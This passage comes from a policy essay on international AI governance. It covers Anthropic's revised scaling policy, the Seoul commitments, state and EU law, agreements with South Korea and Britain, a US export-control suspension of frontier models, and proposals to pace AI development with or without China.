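Anthropic still presents the RSP in its Transparency Hub as one of the ways it meets the Seoul commitments. But the RSP no longer contains Anthropic's Seoul promise to hold back, regardless of what competitors do, any model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds.

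Whether that is a breach depends on how one reads a single sentence, in which the signatories agreed that their "approaches" could evolve if they explained the changes publicly. The passage counts everything in the eight numbered paragraphs as an approach, including the pledge to stop in the fourth. On this reading, Anthropic followed the rules because it published its reasons at length, and any signatory could drop the strongest part of the agreement in the same way. One could reply that companies reserved the right to change their methods, but not to release a model they consider intolerably dangerous. No court or institute has the authority to decide between these readings.

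The main weakness of an international agreement built on company policies is that companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No government has a say. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, and one gave the trust more power over outside reviews, so frequent rewriting doesn't always weaken the policy. But a government that signed up to the Seoul approach in 2024 could not have known what company policies it would be relying on two years later.

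Another difficulty is that some promises depend on what competitors do. If each company waits for proof that the others are being careful, none of them has to act first. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. Reliable outside testing of the kind Sellitto asked for could lead the same promises to encourage caution instead, because each company could see that the others were holding back.

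### From promises to law

Defenders of voluntary pledges see them as a step toward law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, Wildeford compares AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices that regulators later built on. Lawmakers can see which practices work before they require them. Courts can also use common industry practice to decide whether a company was negligent, so a pledge that enough companies follow may gain some legal force without a new law.

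California's SB 53 is the best evidence for this view. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it, so a company can be fined for breaking its own policy. Anthropic says the principles behind policies like its own helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code for AI developers. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the resemblance is plain. An idea that one company tried in 2023 became a legal requirement in California in under two and a half years.

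However, the law has an important gap, because the company still writes the framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and a vague promise is hard to break. SB 53 may give companies a reason to promise less, since a specific promise is easier to enforce against them.

Anthropic also puts its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and it says the RSP remains voluntary. So it probably didn't risk a fine when it loosened the RSP two months later.

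Wildeford also gives the opposing argument that a company can leave a voluntary commitment at any time, for any reason, and that competition gives companies an incentive to do so. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, and there may not be that much time for AI. Companies' record on the Seoul commitments mostly supports this objection. The known consequences for those that published no framework are poor grades and some bad press. Mistral, which received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly for others to inspect and adapt.

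State law is starting to deal with part of the problem. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). But four of the six original Seoul signatories without a full framework are based in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, where an American state has much less influence.

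## How should companies and allied governments work together on frontier risks?

Sellitto has not publicly set out a plan for this. Anthropic has backed European rules, agreements with individual governments and a US-led coalition, but each approach has a serious weakness. The coalition has looked less stable since June 2026, when the US government cut off its allies' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models.

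### What did South Korea get?

Sellitto's clearest recorded part in this work is the May 2026 meeting with South Korean officials. According to MLex, the officials proposed that Anthropic work with Korean companies or institutions on cybersecurity, and asked for information to help them prepare for vulnerability disclosures. The two sides also discussed South Korea's main AI law (the AI Basic Act) and joint work on model safety with the country's AI Safety Institute.

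The request about vulnerabilities was probably the most urgent. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. Once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is exposed. A government that knows a large batch of fixes is coming can warn its banks and hospitals.

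Foreign governments had reason to worry about being told late. Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations used Mythos Preview to secure their software, was at first open only to US participants. Cameron Kerry writes in Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes to export American AI* that he heard foreign diplomats complain about the restriction.

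Five weeks after the May meeting, Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's science ministry. Anthropic (2026) announced it along with a new Seoul office. The company and the Korean institute will test how safely Anthropic's models behave in Korean, which is useful because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. Anthropic will also exchange information with the ministry on cyber threats that involve AI.

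In its summary, Anthropic mentions no right for the institute to test models before release, no level of risk at which the company would hold a model back, and no penalty for either side. It is also unclear whether the exchange on cyber threats includes early warning of flaws that Claude finds.

Sellitto may have helped negotiate the memorandum but isn't named in the announcement. The only Anthropic executive it quotes is KiYoung Choi, who runs the Korean business.

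### Sellitto's own words since 2025

No remarks by Sellitto from 2025 or 2026 have turned up. Sellitto was listed as a speaker at the Asia Summit in Singapore, which the Milken Institute (2026) scheduled for October 7–9. The speaker page has a biography but no account of what they said.

"AI & Tech Brief: Pacing AI without Washington", which is listed on Sellitto's CNAS profile, is most likely a newsletter story that quotes or mentions Sellitto. The Washington Post's subscription service has a newsletter called *AI & Tech Brief*, and a journalist wrote an edition from March 2026 (Guggenheim, 2026). The two Las Vegas stories on the same profile would fit this explanation. So would CNAS's *Press* list, which labels a military briefing on naval mines in the Gulf "By Tom Shugart" but quotes Shugart as an outside expert in the summary.

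The journalist who wrote the story about pacing is still unidentified, and Sellitto's part in it is still unknown. The company positions below are therefore those of Anthropic, its other executives or its competitors.

### European law

The EU AI Act is the most binding available option. It places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, but the Act still applies to Meta.

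Anthropic announced the same month that it intended to sign the Code. It argued that the Code would set a baseline for the industry by requiring companies to document how they identify and reduce severe risks, as Anthropic already did under its RSP. It also made an economic argument, citing an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. Signing served Anthropic's commercial interest as well as its principles, because a company that already pays for this work gains when its rivals have to do it too.

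Anthropic's conditions read more like requests. It wanted the EU to implement the rules thoughtfully and keep them flexible as testing methods improve. It also wrote that "third-party organizations like the Frontier Model Forum play a critical role" in setting safety practices and evaluation standards. The forum is hardly a third party, since its members are AI developers, including Anthropic. It may well understand testing better than most regulators, but any standards it writes come from the industry itself.

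The Code partly meets Sellitto's request at VivaTech. It requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office each new version of their safety framework within five business days, so a regulator would at least receive a rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026.

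Binding rules can still be unclear. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. The institute thinks this may be partly because companies are unsure how far the duty extends.

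European law can set conditions for models that companies sell in Europe, but it can't require companies or the US government to make a model available there.

### Britain's ties to Anthropic

Britain has closer ties to Anthropic than South Korea does. Britain and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2025 on using AI in public services, and the UK AI Security Institute tested several of the company's models before release. In October 2025 it emerged that Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley Park summit as prime minister, was joining Anthropic as a paid senior adviser.

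ACOBA, the committee that vetted such jobs, allowed this on conditions. Sunak could not use privileged information from government, lobby the UK government for Anthropic, or advise the company on UK government bids and contracts. The limits on lobbying and contracts ended in July 2026, two years after Sunak left office. Sunak told the committee that the job would be about strategy and world events, not UK policy, and that the fees would go to charity.

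There is no sign that Sunak broke these conditions, though ACOBA had no power to punish anyone who did. The appointment still looks awkward, because as prime minister he asked AI companies for voluntary promises and then went on to work for one of them. This will not reassure people who already doubted those promises.

None of these ties guaranteed that Britain could test a model. Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026, 19 months after signing the memorandum. Such agreements record what both sides intend to do, and either can usually stop without breaking any law. Their main advantage is speed. South Korea went from a meeting to a signed document in five weeks, while the EU took more than three years to turn its proposal for the AI Act into law.

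### A coalition led by the United States

At the June 2026 meeting of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an international forum for testing models.

Their ideas may be more similar than they sound. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored but US AI policy is still a mess* (2026) describes Altman's plan, which is also for a US-led system. In it, at least the Western governments would cooperate on shared standards and get shared access in return.

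This bargain could benefit everyone. Allies would get advanced AI and some say over the tests, and companies would face fewer conflicting rules. But it only works if allies believe Washington will keep its commitments.

They had a recent reason to doubt it. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company suspend all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a restricted model of the same class. Access returned in stages through July 1.

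Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few foreign customers could have depended on it. Those with access to Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The greater damage was to allies' confidence, because they learned that the US could take away a model overnight. Even South Korea's new memorandum, which Anthropic announced during the suspension, gave the country no way to get the models back.

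Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), she said Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies" on one company or one foreign country. Kerry counted some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, meaning AI under a country's own control. Many of these projects must have started before June, but the cutoff is a strong argument for continuing them.

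Kerry saw a similar reaction in 2013, when he was acting US commerce secretary and Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how American intelligence collected data from US internet companies. The damage lasted, and two years later the EU's top court struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States, largely because of what Snowden had revealed.

Some allies may turn to China instead. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to shift, "at least on the margin", toward Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so no government can switch them off from abroad. The Trump administration was trying to persuade allies to adopt American AI at the same time, and the cutoff can only have made that harder.

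### The security case for the controls

Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, defended the brief curbs on foreign access in an interview, saying they were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...*).

The danger is real, because a model that finds thousands of flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. Fortune noted that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US and four other English-speaking countries, had warned of an imminent cyber threat from advanced AI. Later evidence also helps Helberg's case. In September, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) collects news stories about the report, including one about Iran using Claude to target US Navy ships and another about the Houthis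 trying to build ballistic missiles with Claude.

If officials believed that a new model's safeguards might fail, it was defensible to stop the model before investigating further, because a company can't take back what an attacker has already learned from it. But this argument is much weaker for cutting off allied governments and the people who protect their hospitals and power grids than for cutting off hostile states and criminals. Those defenders needed the same tools to find flaws before attackers did.

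The US later made the problem worse by drawing up a voluntary framework for testing models before release and keeping the rules private. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Allies have the same difficulty, since they can't tell what might trigger the next cutoff.

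It would help if the US promised its partners, in writing, notice before a suspension and continued access for their testing institutes while it lasts. The White House's reported attempt in September to put its own testers ahead of Britain's, though short-lived, suggests that it was not considering such guarantees.

### Can countries agree to slow down?

Pacing would require more of allies than shared testing does, because they would have to agree on how fast companies may advance. In 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers called on the US government to help pace AI development in a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to headlines gathered by The AI Daily Brief. Amodei published an essay that September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders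 Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026).

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says "pacing" is a vague term that could cover many different policies. The institute finds good evidence of rapid progress toward automating AI research, but is much less certain how far this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. It recommends preparing now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. It also warns against deciding lightly to slow AI development, since more advanced AI would bring benefits too.

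A company that slows down by itself may achieve very little. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is only a model's output, but it makes sense that one company's pause does little while its rivals keep going.

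The newest international agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, does not set a pace either. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on November 9, 2026. The Next Web reported in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026) that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

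The words "where appropriate" leave companies about as much freedom as the Seoul commitments did. The incident alerts could be more valuable if the signatories send them.

### Does an agreement need China?

The case for starting with allies is that they already trust each other enough to share some secrets, and several have institutes that can test models. They can compare test results and warn each other about incidents whether or not China takes part. Other countries could join once the system works.

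Anthropic has also argued that China is not a willing partner. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that the Chinese Communist Party "does not seek complementarity or coexistence" with the United States or its allies. Anthropic bars companies anywhere from using its services if they are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. If Chhabra is right, waiting for China would only delay steps that allies can take now. Sellitto has no known public position on including China.

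The case against an allied pause rests on how close China is to the US. Hassabis estimated in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind in frontier AI. If the allies stopped and China did not, China would catch up in about six months, and the allies would then have to resume or accept second place. Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, wants stronger regulation urgently but argues in GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026) that the race with China makes it harder to slow down.

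Open-weight models are another problem for a coalition without China. Fortune pointed out that users can easily remove these models' safety filters, so a dangerous Chinese model could spread through allied countries whatever rules their own companies followed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China. The coalition would restrict dangerous research and cap the computation used to train a model. Because the members would not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips to check that everyone complied.

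An inspector who knows how many chips a country has, and how fast they are, can work out the largest model it could train in a given time. For example, a data center with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could do about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Hidden chips would defeat this method. So would algorithms that get the same ability from less computation, unless the cap on computation fell over time.

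*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that whether such agreements are politically feasible can depend on whether each state can check that the others are complying. The US and China are a long way from inspecting each other's data centers. Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) that Donald Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in November, said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Even so, the reported agreement is some evidence that China is interested in cooperating.

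Allies can reasonably start working together on testing and incident alerts without China, because both are useful however few countries take part. But a limit on the pace of AI development that excluded China would probably last only as long as the American lead. The allies could use that time to develop ways of checking compliance and try them on each other first, so that they have something workable to offer Beijing.
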